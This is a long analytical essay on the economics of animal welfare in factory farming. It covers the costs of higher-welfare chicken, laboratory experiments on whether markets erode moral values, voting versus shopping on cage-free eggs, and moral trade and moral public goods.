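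Confinement saves on land, buildings and labour. Swedish farmers typically keep about 36 kg of chicken per square metre, which Faunalytics' *Chicken Welfare Versus Emissions* describes as similar to other European countries. If each bird weighs 2.2 kg, that is about 16 birds per square metre, each with slightly less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper.

Crowding can be profitable even when it makes birds sick and slows their growth, because the farmer's profit depends on the barn as a whole. Suppose a barn costs $1,000 per flock to run, and each of 1,000 birds earns the farmer $2 after paying for its feed. He makes $1,000. If he squeezes in 1,500 birds and illness cuts the earnings from each to $1.60, he makes $1,400, even though every bird is worse off.

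Some suppliers now sell stacked cages for meat chickens. Each cage is 50 cm high and holds 60 to 120 birds, and the stacks fit two to four times as many birds on the same floor area as an ordinary barn. Removing cages does not solve every problem. *Do Laying Hens with Keel Bone Fractures Experience Pain?* found that hens with broken breastbones feel pain, and notes that this matters in cage-free barns too. The researchers thought it neither appropriate nor achievable to give painkillers to commercial flocks, and recommended breeding hens with stronger bones and designing better housing. *The Relationship between Animal Welfare and Farm Profitability* found similar total welfare scores for caged and free-range hens on a sample of Chinese egg farms. The free-range hens had more room and fewer mites, but less space at the feeders and drinkers.

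Better coordination between people also contributed. In the American chicken industry, one company commonly owns the hatchery, the feed mill, the slaughterhouse and the birds, and pays farmers under contract to raise them. This avoids much of the bargaining between stages. Suppose a new breed has extra breast meat worth 10 cents per bird to the slaughterhouse, but more of the birds die on the farm, and the extra deaths cost 3 cents per bird raised. An independent farmer would refuse the breed until someone agreed to compensate him. A company that owns the birds throughout gains 7 cents per bird, so it adopts the breed at once on hundreds of farms.

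The birds' suffering affects this decision only through the 3 cents. The farmer who sees them every day might mind more, but he usually has no say over their breed, feed or slaughter date. This central control could also make reform quicker, because a company can change every barn with one decision if it has a reason to. Norsk Kylling, a Norwegian producer owned by a supermarket chain, has moved all its production to a higher welfare standard.

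### The price of an hour of pain

That standard is the European Chicken Commitment, which a group of non-profits drew up for food companies to adopt voluntarily. It requires slower-growing breeds, more space, natural light and things for the birds to do. A summary of Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system* gives two figures for the cost of producing these birds in the Netherlands. One assumes *thinning*, sending part of a flock to slaughter early so that the rest have more room.

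The Stockholm Environment Institute describes a study which found that slower-growing chickens experience at least 33 fewer hours of intense pain than fast-growing ones. Dividing the extra cost of raising a slower-growing 2.2 kg bird by those hours gives the cost of sparing a chicken one hour of intense pain.

| | Conventional | Commitment, with thinning | Commitment, without thinning |
|---|---|---|---|
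| Cost per kg of live chicken | €1.04 | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Cost per bird | €2.28 | €2.74 | €2.89 |
| Extra cost per bird | – | €0.46 | €0.61 |
| Extra cost per hour of pain avoided | – | 1.4 cents | 1.9 cents |

If farmers pass on the whole cost, someone who eats 20 chickens a year would pay about €9 to €12 more and spare the chickens 660 hours of intense pain. A self-interested buyer will not pay even that unless they get something in return, such as better-tasting meat.

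The extra cost is plausible. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a bird that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kg needs 27% more feed energy than one that takes about five weeks. If feed is two-thirds of the cost, this alone would raise costs by 18%. The Dutch cost increases are 20% and 27%, but they also include the extra space. The comparison is rough, because the bird in the calculation may grow more slowly than those on Dutch farms.

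The hours are harder to check. They come from the Welfare Footprint Framework, a method that adds up the time an animal spends in states of different intensity. For example, *The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle* divides each day's overheating into segments and treats the discomfort in each one separately. It bases the divisions on evidence such as when cattle give up trying to cool themselves.

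Suppose that 30% of fast-growing chickens go lame for ten days each, and that the lameness is disabling for eight hours a day. That averages 24 hours per bird. If only 10% of slower-growing chickens go lame in the same way, the average falls to 8 hours, so changing breeds prevents 16 hours per bird. Repeating this for each ailment and adding the results gives a total.

Each step is open to dispute because chickens can't report how much pain they feel. According to Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence*, the 33 hours cover only the two most severe levels, disabling and excruciating pain, and the researchers consider the figure conservative. But Poultry World's *Are higher-welfare systems really too costly or inefficient?* gives a range of 15 to 100 hours per bird, at an extra cost of $1 per kilogram of meat. If a bird yields 1.5 kg of meat, preventing an hour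 of pain costs between 1.5 and 10 US cents.

Leaving out milder discomfort could also favour the slower-growing bird, because it lives longer. A bird that takes 56 days to grow spends about 23 more days, or 552 more hours, in the barn. Suppose all of those hours are mildly unpleasant. If an hour of intense pain is as bad as 20 mildly unpleasant hours, avoiding 33 hours of intense pain makes up for 660 mildly unpleasant ones, and the slower-growing bird is still better off. If it is only ten times as bad, avoiding that pain makes up for just 330, and the slower-growing bird is worse off. Most people would probably consider excruciating pain far more than ten times as bad, but the calculation depends on that judgement as well as on the evidence.

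The cost is in dispute too. UkrAgroConsult's *Animal welfare group clashes with European poultry trade organisation* quotes a campaigner who accepts that the change typically makes chicken more expensive to produce. She cites Norsk Kylling as a firm that made the change without a matching rise in costs. This one case shows that the cost can be low under good conditions, but it may not be for every producer.

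Some reports make reform sound cheaper than it is. Wicked Leeks' *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few paltry pence* puts the cost of preventing an hour of intense pain at less than a hundredth of a cent, but Poultry World explains that this covers only the extra carbon emissions. That figure looks low even for carbon. Wicked Leeks puts the extra emissions at 1 kg of carbon dioxide per kilogram of meat. At €70 a tonne, the extra emissions for a bird with 1.5 kg of meat would cost about 10 cents, or a third of a cent for each of the 33 hours of intense pain prevented.

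### What wiser selfish people would change

Far-sighted self-interested people would still give no weight to a chicken's pain, but they would count the harm factory farming does to people through pandemics, antibiotic resistance and pollution. Each farmer bears only a tiny part of this harm, so better coordination should reduce it. Whether this would help the animals depends on which remedy is cheapest.

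For example, suppose a country's poultry farms create a risk of pandemics that costs its people $10 billion a year on average. Closing the farms would remove the risk but cost people $50 billion a year in lost chicken and eggs. Sealing the barns against wild birds would cost $2 billion a year and remove 80% of the risk. Self-interested people would seal the barns and be $6 billion a year better off, while some birds would lose access to the outdoors. They would close the farms only if the risk cost more than $240 billion a year. During recent outbreaks of bird flu, the British authorities ordered farmers to keep free-range birds indoors.

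Disease also gives producers a financial reason to keep animals healthy. After African swine fever spread through Asia in 2018, culls and deaths helped push up global pork prices by 40%, and Faunalytics cites an estimate that China lost 0.78% of its GDP. But some Chinese firms have since housed pigs in closed, multi-storey buildings, which can keep the virus out without improving the pigs' lives. Vaccines, by contrast, could both protect farmers' income and spare animals the disease.

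Antibiotic resistance could benefit farm animals, because farmers use antibiotics partly to keep crowded animals healthy. If the drugs stopped working, some farmers would give their animals more space or choose hardier breeds. Others might leave sick animals untreated. Suppose a farmer has 1,000 chickens and earns an extra 10 cents on each by selling them as raised without antibiotics. When some fall ill, treating them would save 20 birds worth $3 each, or $60 in total, but he would lose the $100 premium, so he leaves the sick birds untreated and the 20 die.

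Concern about pollution is the most likely to make things worse for the animals. Manure treatment protects rivers without changing the animals' lives. Cutting greenhouse gases can mean raising more animals, because it favors replacing beef with chicken. Even higher-welfare chicken causes 17 to 19 times fewer emissions than beef, according to Faunalytics' summary of Swedish data. If a cow yields 250 kg of meat and a chicken 1.5 kg, replacing one cow takes about 167 chickens. The chickens live shorter lives than the cow, but probably also worse ones.

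The same concern is a reason to keep breeding chickens for fast growth. *The Relationship between Performance, Body Composition, and Processing Yield in Broilers* found that chickens that gain more weight use feed more efficiently, and argues that fast growth is therefore important for the industry's sustainability. This is a good argument about feed, but it counts against the slower-growing breeds that would spare chickens pain. If people responded to the same concern by eating beans instead of meat, farmers would raise fewer animals of every kind.

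### Cheaper substitutes

If people act only out of self-interest, the best hope for farmed animals is substitutes for animal products. Farmers have to feed an animal for weeks or years, and much of that feed goes into keeping it alive. Making equally appealing food directly from plants or cultured cells could avoid that loss. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect making such products to become more efficient than raising animals. If the products also cost less and taste as good, factory farms could close even if nobody cared about the animals.

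Chicken may also not get much cheaper. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that even at the apparent biological limit, broilers would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner and need 8% less feed energy. Farmers can still cut costs in other ways, such as by stacking cages, but substitutes no longer have to compete with chickens that improve as fast as they did from 1957 to 2005.

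Substitutes have not yet reduced total meat production. It rose by 2.5% worldwide in 2025, and poultry grew by 3.7%, its fastest rate since 2019, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Pigs and poultry driving global meat production* (2026). By the early 2020s, plant-based milks made up about 15% of American milk sales, but plant-based meat made up only about 1% of meat sales. Singapore approved the sale of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, in 2020, and the United States followed in 2023, but cultured meat remains a novelty. Florida and Alabama banned it in 2024. The bans would probably not have surprised Olson, since livestock producers are well organised, unlike the people who might one day enjoy cheap cultured meat.

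Even a successful meat substitute might leave a large industry. If it replaced 90% of the meat from each kind of land animal, people would still slaughter almost nine billion of these animals a year. Substitutes might also spare many cattle before they spared many chickens, because mince is probably easier to imitate than a chicken breast. If people switched from beef burgers to plant-based ones and spent the savings on chicken, the number of animals slaughtered could rise.

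Technology that replaces an animal product can also make the animals easier to exploit, as whaling shows. Fossil fuels replaced whale oil in lamps, but the sociologist Richard York argued in 2017 that they did more to help whalers than to protect whales, because they made it cheaper to hunt and process whales. Manufacturers also found new uses for whale oil, including margarine. In York's view, whaling declined only after whalers had destroyed most of the whale population. Something similar could happen in farming if advances that improve substitutes, such as better biotechnology, also lower the cost of raising animals.

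Horses did better than farmed animals. Cars and tractors were cheaper and more powerful, so people in rich countries stopped using horses for most transport and farm work. The switch spared horses a great deal of hard labour without requiring anyone to care about them. This is an encouraging precedent for farmed animals, but a substitute for meat also has to taste like meat.

### Whether the case is exceptional

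Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people to abolish factory farming or make it kinder, because substitutes will improve and people will extend their moral concern to animals. They don't treat either change as certain, and note that meat consumption per person has grown for more than 50 years. Only the improvement in substitutes supports the bargaining argument, since moral concern for animals relies on altruism.

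*Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* predicts that slaughter will keep rising while pasture shrinks in many regions, which suggests that more animals will live on factory farms, perhaps in worse conditions. That forecast covers less than a decade, so it is weak evidence about the next century. If people kept slaughtering 88 billion land animals a year until factory farming ended in 2100, the total from 2026 onwards would be about 6.5 trillion.

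One critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay accepts that factory farming may well end, but doubts that it will prove to be a unique anomaly. Someone in 1921 who predicted that, thanks to moral progress, people would not cause much more suffering in the coming century would have been badly wrong. Chicken meat was then mostly a by-product of keeping hens for eggs, and a forecaster could hardly have imagined 33 billion chickens alive at once. The critic suspects that if people create artificial minds that can suffer, they will repeat the mistake, because such minds would be even stranger to us than animals are. But the critic allows that it may be too early to judge from today's attitudes.

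Optimists can fairly object that the year and the example were chosen in hindsight. Someone in 1821 who assumed that slavery would last for ever would also have been wrong, by being too pessimistic. But slavery is a problem for optimists too. It shows that people have also done large-scale harm for profit to other humans they could overpower. And Britain does not seem to have ended it out of self-interest. The historian Seymour Drescher estimated that abolition and the fall in sugar production that followed cost the country about 5% of its GDP.

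Factory farming arose because chickens were useful, could not refuse, and were cheaper to use when treated worse. The critic is right that the same could happen to any other beings in that position. It need not happen every time, because the cheapest method may not use sentient beings, as when tractors replaced horses. Nobody knows which outcome will be more common. But if a cheaper product is all that ends factory farming, nothing will stop people from doing the same to another creature when it becomes the cheapest way to get what they want.

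## Whether buyers' concern for third parties shows in markets

Real buyers are not purely self-interested. Many people who eat chicken would like the bird to have lived well, and some pay extra for it. If trade passes that concern on to producers, markets might protect animals better than self-interest alone would, but trade might also weaken the concern.

A discount can persuade a buyer who cares a little about third parties to accept a trade that harms them, even if she cares as much as before. In the three-party deal, the buyer gained 4, the producer gained 2 and the animal lost 50. Suppose the buyer gives the animal's welfare a tenth of the weight she gives her own. The animal's loss then bothers her as much as losing 5 herself, so she refuses. But if the producer offers her a discount worth 1.5, she and the producer each end up 0.5 better off, and she accepts. If she gave the animal's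 welfare more than 12% of the weight she gives her own, the producer would lose by offering a discount large enough to persuade her, though he could still look for a buyer who cared less.

### The mouse experiment

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people in Bonn choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were young and healthy, but they lacked certain genetic traits and the laboratory no longer needed them. They would die unless participants saved them, in which case the experimenters bought them and looked after them. Participants first saw a video of how the mice would die.

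Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes the first two conditions. In one, 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. In the other, 72 people bargained in buyer-seller pairs over how to split €20. If a pair agreed, they got the money and a mouse died. A third condition was a larger market with two more sellers than buyers. Both markets ran for ten rounds, and the experimenters picked one round at random to count.

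| | Share willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less |
|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 46% |
| Sellers in a two-person market | 72% |
| Sellers in a larger market | 76% |

Prices in the larger market also fell from round to round, which Falk and Szech took as a further sign of moral decay. They suggested three reasons markets might have this effect. A trade takes two people, so each can feel less responsible. Seeing others trade suggests that trading is acceptable. And bargaining draws attention to money and away from the mouse.

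### Whether the original claim stands

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results show the opposite. Shoppers rarely haggle. Someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate sees two fixed prices and decides alone, much like the people in the first condition. On this view, those people were in the more typical market, and they cared more about the mice. The dispute is partly about what to call a market. Fixed prices model a supermarket better than bargaining does, but the slaughterhouse that supplies the supermarket may well bargain over terms.

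They also pointed out that about the same share of mice died in the first two conditions, 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% when they bargained in pairs. Falk and Szech replied that bargaining should have saved more mice, because both people must agree to a deal. If 45.9% of people would accept €10 or less, both members of a pair would do so only 21% of the time.

But a deal doesn't need two such people, because someone who would accept €5 can trade with someone who wants €15. At least one of the two must be willing to accept €10 or less, which is true of 71% of pairs. So if bargaining had no effect on anyone's values, the share of pairs with a possible deal could be anywhere from 21% to 71%, depending on how far people's prices differ. The actual figure of 47.7% is well within that range, so we can't tell from it whether bargaining changed anyone's values.

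Breyer and Weimann's other main complaint was that the conditions differed in several ways at once. The people who decided alone chose once, while the bargainers went through ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested whether the repetition mattered. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some students decided alone and others bargained in pairs, and within each group some did so once and others ten times.

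| Share accepting 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But bargaining made almost no difference in a single round, and the difference over ten rounds could easily be due to chance. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from repetition.

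Repetition may not have eroded anyone's values either. Like Falk and Szech, the Zurich researchers classified people in the ten-round conditions by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so each person had ten chances to lapse. When classified by median price instead, the share was 57% both among people who decided alone and among those who bargained. That is still above 41%, but the average did not get worse as the rounds went on.

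Among people who decided alone ten times, about 40% named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who decided once. Among the rest, whose prices varied, nearly 90% accepted 10 francs or less at least once, but only 42% did so in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have treated a generous choice in one round as a licence to be selfish in another.

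This evidence therefore does not support the claim that markets erode moral values, though the claim could still be true. Bartling and colleagues say they have not shown markets to be harmless, and they cite other research that may support the claim. For the bargaining argument, the more worrying result may be how many people took the money in every condition.

### Where concern shows up

Some buyers pay more to avoid harming third parties. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market where the version of a product that cost least to make harmed a third party, and a version that cost more to make did less harm. Many of the Swiss buyers and sellers kept choosing the less harmful version, and it sold at a higher price. So if buyers know which product does less harm and can choose it, a market can give producers some incentive to reduce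 harm.

In real shops, a higher price is less clear evidence of concern for third parties. Fair production often costs more, so the price may reflect only that cost. Also, part of the demand for higher-welfare meat is self-interested, because many shoppers think it is safer or tastes better.

Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, ran an experiment without production costs. They put 640 students in markets of ten traders, where a buyer and a seller who made a deal split €21.40. In half the markets, each deal also cancelled a donation of the same amount to UNICEF, enough to vaccinate 50 children against measles.

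Concern for the children showed mainly in the number of deals. When trading harmed nobody, traders made 98% to 100% of the possible deals. When it harmed the children, they made 67% with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, and up to 93% with unequal numbers. About one person in nine never traded. Prices depended mostly on which side had more traders. They fell when there were more sellers, even if trading harmed nobody, and rose when there were more buyers, even if trading harmed the children. Falling prices in the mouse market are therefore poor evidence of moral decay, because that market had more sellers than buyers.

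Sutter and colleagues also found that a refusal to trade mattered much more on the side of the market with fewer traders. With four buyers and six sellers, at most four deals are possible. If one buyer refuses, the maximum falls to three, but if one seller refuses, another can take her place. In the experiment, each refusal on the side with fewer traders cut the number of deals by about 1.1. A refusal on the crowded side had almost no effect on the number of deals, but moved the price about €1.60 closer to an equal split. Sellers on the crowded side who refused for the children's sake therefore mostly got better terms for the other sellers.

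Farmers can raise fewer hens if fewer people buy eggs, so a shopper who refuses to buy them is harder to replace than one of the six sellers. But her refusal lowers the price slightly, and other people then buy a little more, so she spares fewer hens than it would have taken to lay the eggs she gave up.

People may also stop trying to prevent harm if they expect others to cause it anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) put people in groups of eight, where eight mice would die if even one member chose money. More people chose the money than when each decided the fate of one mouse.

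This need not mean that they cared less. Suppose each of the other seven has a 54% chance of refusing the money, as in the first mouse experiment. All seven would refuse only 1.3% of the time, so the eighth person's refusal would save all eight mice 1.3% of the time, or about a tenth of a mouse on average. When she decides alone, refusing the same money saves a whole mouse. Someone who values a mouse's life at €50 would give up €10 to save one, but not to save a tenth of one.

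Greater wealth could help. Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising buyers' incomes in the laboratory increased the share of their purchases that were socially responsible. But total harm can still rise if richer people buy more. If they buy twice as much and the harmful share falls from 80% to 70%, the number of harmful purchases rises by 75%.

According to idw, a German science news service, a 2024 study by Bartling and three co-authors found that public discussion can also promote responsible behaviour in markets. The study did not cover differences in nationality or income, which could make agreement harder.

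### Voting for better cages and buying cheap eggs

In 2008, about 63% of California's voters backed Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens room to stand up, turn around and spread their wings. At the time, probably less than a tenth of the eggs sold in the state were cage-free. The measure did not clearly ban every kind of cage, so a vote for it was not quite a vote for cage-free eggs. But in 2018 Californians passed Proposition 12, which did require cage-free housing, by a similar margin.

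According to Modern Farmer's *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013), some people in the egg industry suggested that voters are more sympathetic to animals than shoppers are. That can explain only part of the gap. If 60% of shoppers voted and 63% of those voted yes, then 38% of shoppers voted yes. If they had all bought only cage-free eggs, and as many eggs as the average shopper, the market share of cage-free eggs would have been about four times as high as it was.

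Modern Farmer also reports that research by the agricultural economists Jayson Lusk and F. Bailey Norwood is evidence against the industry's explanation. They recruited people from different parts of the United States, gave them a crash course in modern farming, and had a computer program ask them confidentially how much they would pay.

The crash course matters because ordinary shoppers may know little about how farmers house hens or what the labels mean. People also eat many eggs in cakes or restaurant meals, where they aren't offered a choice of hen housing. Better information could close some of the gap, but it might not make people pay more. Tonsor (2013), summarising his own research on animal welfare, reported that online videos influenced people's perceptions but not how much they were willing to pay.

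Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, studied whether people support government action on causes they would not donate to themselves. They surveyed more than 3,500 people online, using hypothetical scenarios in which people could donate money, support government action, or do both. When asked to choose between public and private action, most preferred a combination. This suggests that many people do not see a law as a replacement for their own efforts. But because the donations were hypothetical, respondents could be generous without giving up any money.

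### Why people might do both

People who care about hens could have good reason to vote for a law and still buy the cheaper eggs. Suppose a state has 10 million households, each of which eats the eggs of two hens. Cage-free eggs would cost a household $20 more a year, and one shopper would pay up to $5 a year to get a hen out of a cage. If she switches, she pays $20 to get two hens out of cages, which is worth only $10 to her, so she buys the caged eggs. A law would also cost her $20, but it would get 20 million hens out of cages. That is surely worth more than $20 to someone who would pay $5 for one hen, so she will vote for the law.

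Economists often treat farm animal welfare as a public good, since everyone who cares about the animals benefits when anyone pays to improve their lives. *Animal Welfare Economics* (Lusk and Norwood 2011) discusses this kind of market failure and possible remedies. If this explains the gap, the market share of cage-free eggs greatly understates how much people care, because each shopper can buy only a small part of the improvement.

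Voters may instead misjudge what a law will cost them. Tonsor found that the public does not know how such measures affect retail prices. Someone might vote yes expecting to pay 10 cents more for a dozen eggs, but would have voted no if she had known it would be 60 cents. Others might overestimate the cost by judging from today's price for cage-free eggs, which may be high partly because few farms produce them and could fall if a law made every farm switch.

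The third possibility is that the vote is *cheap talk*, a statement the speaker gives up almost nothing to make, so it is weak evidence of what she would give up. Suppose a voter would not pay $20 a year for the law, even if it frees all the hens. But voting yes makes her feel like a kind person, and that feeling is worth one cent to her. She loses the $20 only if her vote decides the result. If the chance of that is below one in 2,000, she does better by voting yes, and in a state with millions of voters the chance is normally far lower.

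This is different from the case of the shopper who wants collective action. The good feeling from voting yes keeps its full value even when the vote is unlikely to decide the result. That small chance reduces the hens' expected benefit and the expected cost by the same proportion, so someone who thinks the law is worth $20 to her has the same reason to vote yes however many people vote.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

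All three explanations predict that people will vote yes and then buy the cheap product, so a ballot result cannot distinguish them. But they predict different responses to a change in the terms of the choice.

| | People want collective action | Voters misjudge the cost | Voting is cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell voters the true price increase | Support holds | Support falls | Support holds |
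| Make each vote more likely to decide the result | Support holds | Support holds | Support falls |
| Offer a contract, with its price stated, that binds people only if most others sign | Many sign | Few sign | Few sign |

Researchers could run the second test with real food and small groups. Ten people might vote on whether all of them must pay $2 extra for a meal made with cage-free eggs. In some groups the vote would always count, and in others it would count only one time in 100. If far more people voted yes when the vote rarely counted, some of them would be voting yes only because they probably wouldn't have to pay. The researchers would have to keep votes secret, because people might otherwise vote yes to impress the others.

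The leprosy experiment suggests that people often act on their concern for others, though less than their stated standards would require. Of 62 people in a separate group, 61 expected most others to judge taking 20 francs inappropriate. Yet of those who decided alone in a single round, 62% would take some amount up to 20 francs. The other 38% refused even 20 francs of real money. However, they knew that refusing would secure the donation, whereas a shopper never sees which hen she has helped. They may also have behaved better because researchers would see their choices.

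California's second vote is weak evidence against the idea that voters misjudged the cost. Egg prices rose when Proposition 2 took effect in 2015, but voters passed a stricter law three years later. If most of the first law's supporters had badly underestimated the price increase, support should have fallen. But bird flu also raised egg prices in 2015, so many shoppers may not have linked the increase to their vote. They may also have kept voting yes because it made them feel kind and a single vote was very unlikely to decide the result.

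## Bargaining on behalf of those who cannot

Animals have nothing to offer the people who use them in exchange for better treatment, but someone who cares about them can pay for it. In the deal where the buyer gained 4, the producer gained 2 and the animal lost 50, better conditions could have cut the animal's loss to 20 and cost the producer only 2. Suppose a bystander gives the animal's welfare a tenth of the weight she gives her own. The improvement is worth 3 to her, so she can pay the producer 2.5 to make it, and she, the producer and the animal all end up better off. This trade requires a bystander who isn't purely self-interested, though she needs to care only a little about the animal.

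### Paying for a better world

Economists and philosophers call this kind of deal a *moral trade*, meaning that at least one side gains what it regards as a morally better world. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because farmed animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poorest people, but he thinks animals don't matter morally, and he eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. Without changing each other's minds, they agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul's small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animals at a modest cost.

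Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating meat at work. Friends can ask each other, and strangers could put down deposits they would lose if they cheated. It is harder to know what would have happened without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria's money buys nothing for animals, and no contract can settle this because Paul may not know either. Ord thinks this problem is smallest between friends and over short periods.

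Paying people to stop causing harm may also encourage others to start. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might begin eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord expects this to reduce the benefits of moral trade but not to make it harmful, because people would stop making offers that they believed made things worse. That seems too optimistic when many people are making offers. If each offer spares ten animals but encourages strangers to eat twelve more, the person paying would see only the ten spared and might keep making offers.

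So far, people have made few moral trades through organised markets. Before the 2012 US election, the website Repledge planned to pair donations to the Republicans with equal donations to the Democrats and send the money to charities instead, since the donations would largely have cancelled each other out. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission whether this was legal, the commissioners split 3–3, and the site closed before making any trades.

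### What a minority can afford

In Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a minority who care about the powerless could help them a lot through trade. Even if most people care little about digital minds, the few who care a lot could pay the others to treat those minds better, if this is cheap enough. They compare this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because the other owners would rather have his money.

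How cheap is cheap enough? Suppose the people who care have a share s of all income, and everyone else would lose a fraction c of theirs by treating the powerless better. The minority can cover this loss only if

s ≥ c(1−s), or s ≥ c/(1+c).

If better treatment costs everyone else 2% of their income, the minority needs just under 2% of all income and has to spend all of it. If it costs 0.1%, a minority with 1% of all income can pay for it with about a tenth of its income. MacAskill and Moorhouse count minorities as small as one in a million, but a group with a millionth of all income could only buy changes that cost everyone else less than about a millionth of their income.

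Better lives for chickens might be affordable. For someone who eats 20 chickens a year, raising them to the European Chicken Commitment's standard would add about €9 to €12 to the yearly cost. If everyone ate that many and 5% of people paid the extra for everyone else, each payer would spend about €175 to €230 a year. If only 1% paid, each would spend €900 to €1,200. Many people in rich countries could afford that, but each would prefer the others to pay. Producers could also ask for more than their extra costs if they knew how much the payers cared.

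Power also has to be spread widely enough that some of the people who hold it care about those who cannot bargain. If one person in 1,000 cares and ten people chosen at random control everything, there is a 1% chance that any of them cares. With 1,000 people in control, the chance is 63%. The chance for a small group may be even lower, because people who seize power are not a random sample. Even where power is widely shared, a majority can vote to ban something the minority would have paid for.

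The deals must also be enforceable. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very advanced AI to make unbreakable contracts possible and to find deals that people would miss. But an animal can't report a breach. If Victoria pays a farmer for bigger pens and he secretly stops treating sick pigs, the contract helps them only if it requires treatment and she can check that he provides it.

Finally, it helps if the same resources can satisfy both sides. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could build a society whose members have both. Two groups that each want everyone to worship a different god have less to offer each other, even though their views seem more alike. A good meat substitute could satisfy both meat eaters and people who worry about animals. Someone who loves bullfights is harder to satisfy, because what he enjoys harms the bull.

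Even a perfect compromise can bring only limited gains. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers two people who each own a galaxy and each want as much as possible of a different thing. If they found a use of both galaxies that was almost ideal for each of them, each would get twice as much. To get 100 times as much this way, they would need 98 more galaxy owners and a plan that was almost ideal for all 100 sets of values.

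### When many people care a little

The gains can be much larger if people share a goal, even one that none of them cares about much. A *moral public good* is an outcome that many people want for moral reasons and that all of them get no matter who pays for it. For people who dislike factory farming, its end would be a moral public good.

Suppose each of N people has one unit of money to spend, and each values a unit spent on the shared goal at α (alpha) of a unit spent on themselves. Someone who pays alone gives up 1 and gains α, so she pays only if α is at least 1. If all N people agree to pay, each still gives up 1, but N units now go to the goal, and each gains Nα. They all benefit if

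Nα > 1.

With a million people and α = 0.001, someone who pays alone gets back a thousandth of what she gives up, but if everyone pays, each person gets back 1,000 times what they give up. The agreement becomes worthwhile once just over 1,000 people join. So people who care 1,000 times more about their own spending than about the animals could all prefer to spend everything on the animals, if the others did the same.

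Paul Christiano named these goods in *Moral public goods*, where he imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, who have 90% of the income. A coin is worth about 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. A noble who gives a coin to a peasant therefore gains only 1% as much, by his own values, as he loses. If a tax takes a coin from every noble and gives the 1,000 coins to peasants, each noble gains ten times what he loses. Every noble would therefore vote for the tax, even though he wouldn't donate on his own.

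One reader objected that real nobles got rich by taking from peasants, so stopping the nobles would be simpler. The same objection applies to farmed animals, since some of the people who would pay for better treatment also cause the harm by what they buy. But the calculation doesn't depend on how the harm began.

### Unequal wealth

If everyone gives the same fraction of their wealth, someone with wealth w in a group with total wealth W gives up w for every αW she gains. She therefore benefits only if her share of the group's wealth, w/W, is below α. If α = 0.001, anyone who owns more than a thousandth of the group's wealth will refuse.

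Suppose one of the million people owns half of the million units. The others can go ahead without her, and each of them still gets back about 1,000 times what they give. If they threaten to call off the agreement unless she joins, she will pay about 500 units, a thousandth of her wealth, to save it. But if 100 people own everything in equal shares, Nα is only 0.1, so they will not reach an agreement.

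Forethought illustrates this with a world that has $100 trillion and up to 10 billion people to spend it. Each person wants some basic comforts, then as many simulated copies of themselves as possible. They also care about a shared goal, such as creating flourishing civilisations, but they value a dollar spent on it one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on their own copies.

| | Basic comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared goal |
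|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, joint agreement | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

In the last row, Nα is 2, so people give up their copies and even some of their comforts. With four billion people, Nα would be 0.8, and they would keep their copies.

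Spreading wealth more widely does not always help. Suppose 1,000 people share 10,000 units of wealth, and each wants exactly one unit for themselves before spending anything on the shared goal, so together they spend 9,000 on the goal. A dictator with the same tastes would keep one unit and spend 9,999 on the goal, though the other 999 people would get nothing for themselves.

The bigger worry is that people may not give more even when a bargain makes their gifts do more good. Forethought notes that people today rarely give more when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar, as if they had set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes. Someone who always gives 2% will still give 2% if a bargain multiplies the effect of her gift by a million. Forethought expects people's spending to become more responsive once they are extremely rich, but it is very unsure what they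 will want.

### Free-riding

Each of the million people does best by not contributing while the others do, as with the households that could share a well. Someone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit and loses only the 0.001 that her contribution would have been worth to her.

One remedy is an *assurance contract*, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal voids it. Even if each person has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing or forgetting, a group of a million people will all sign only about 0.005% of the time.

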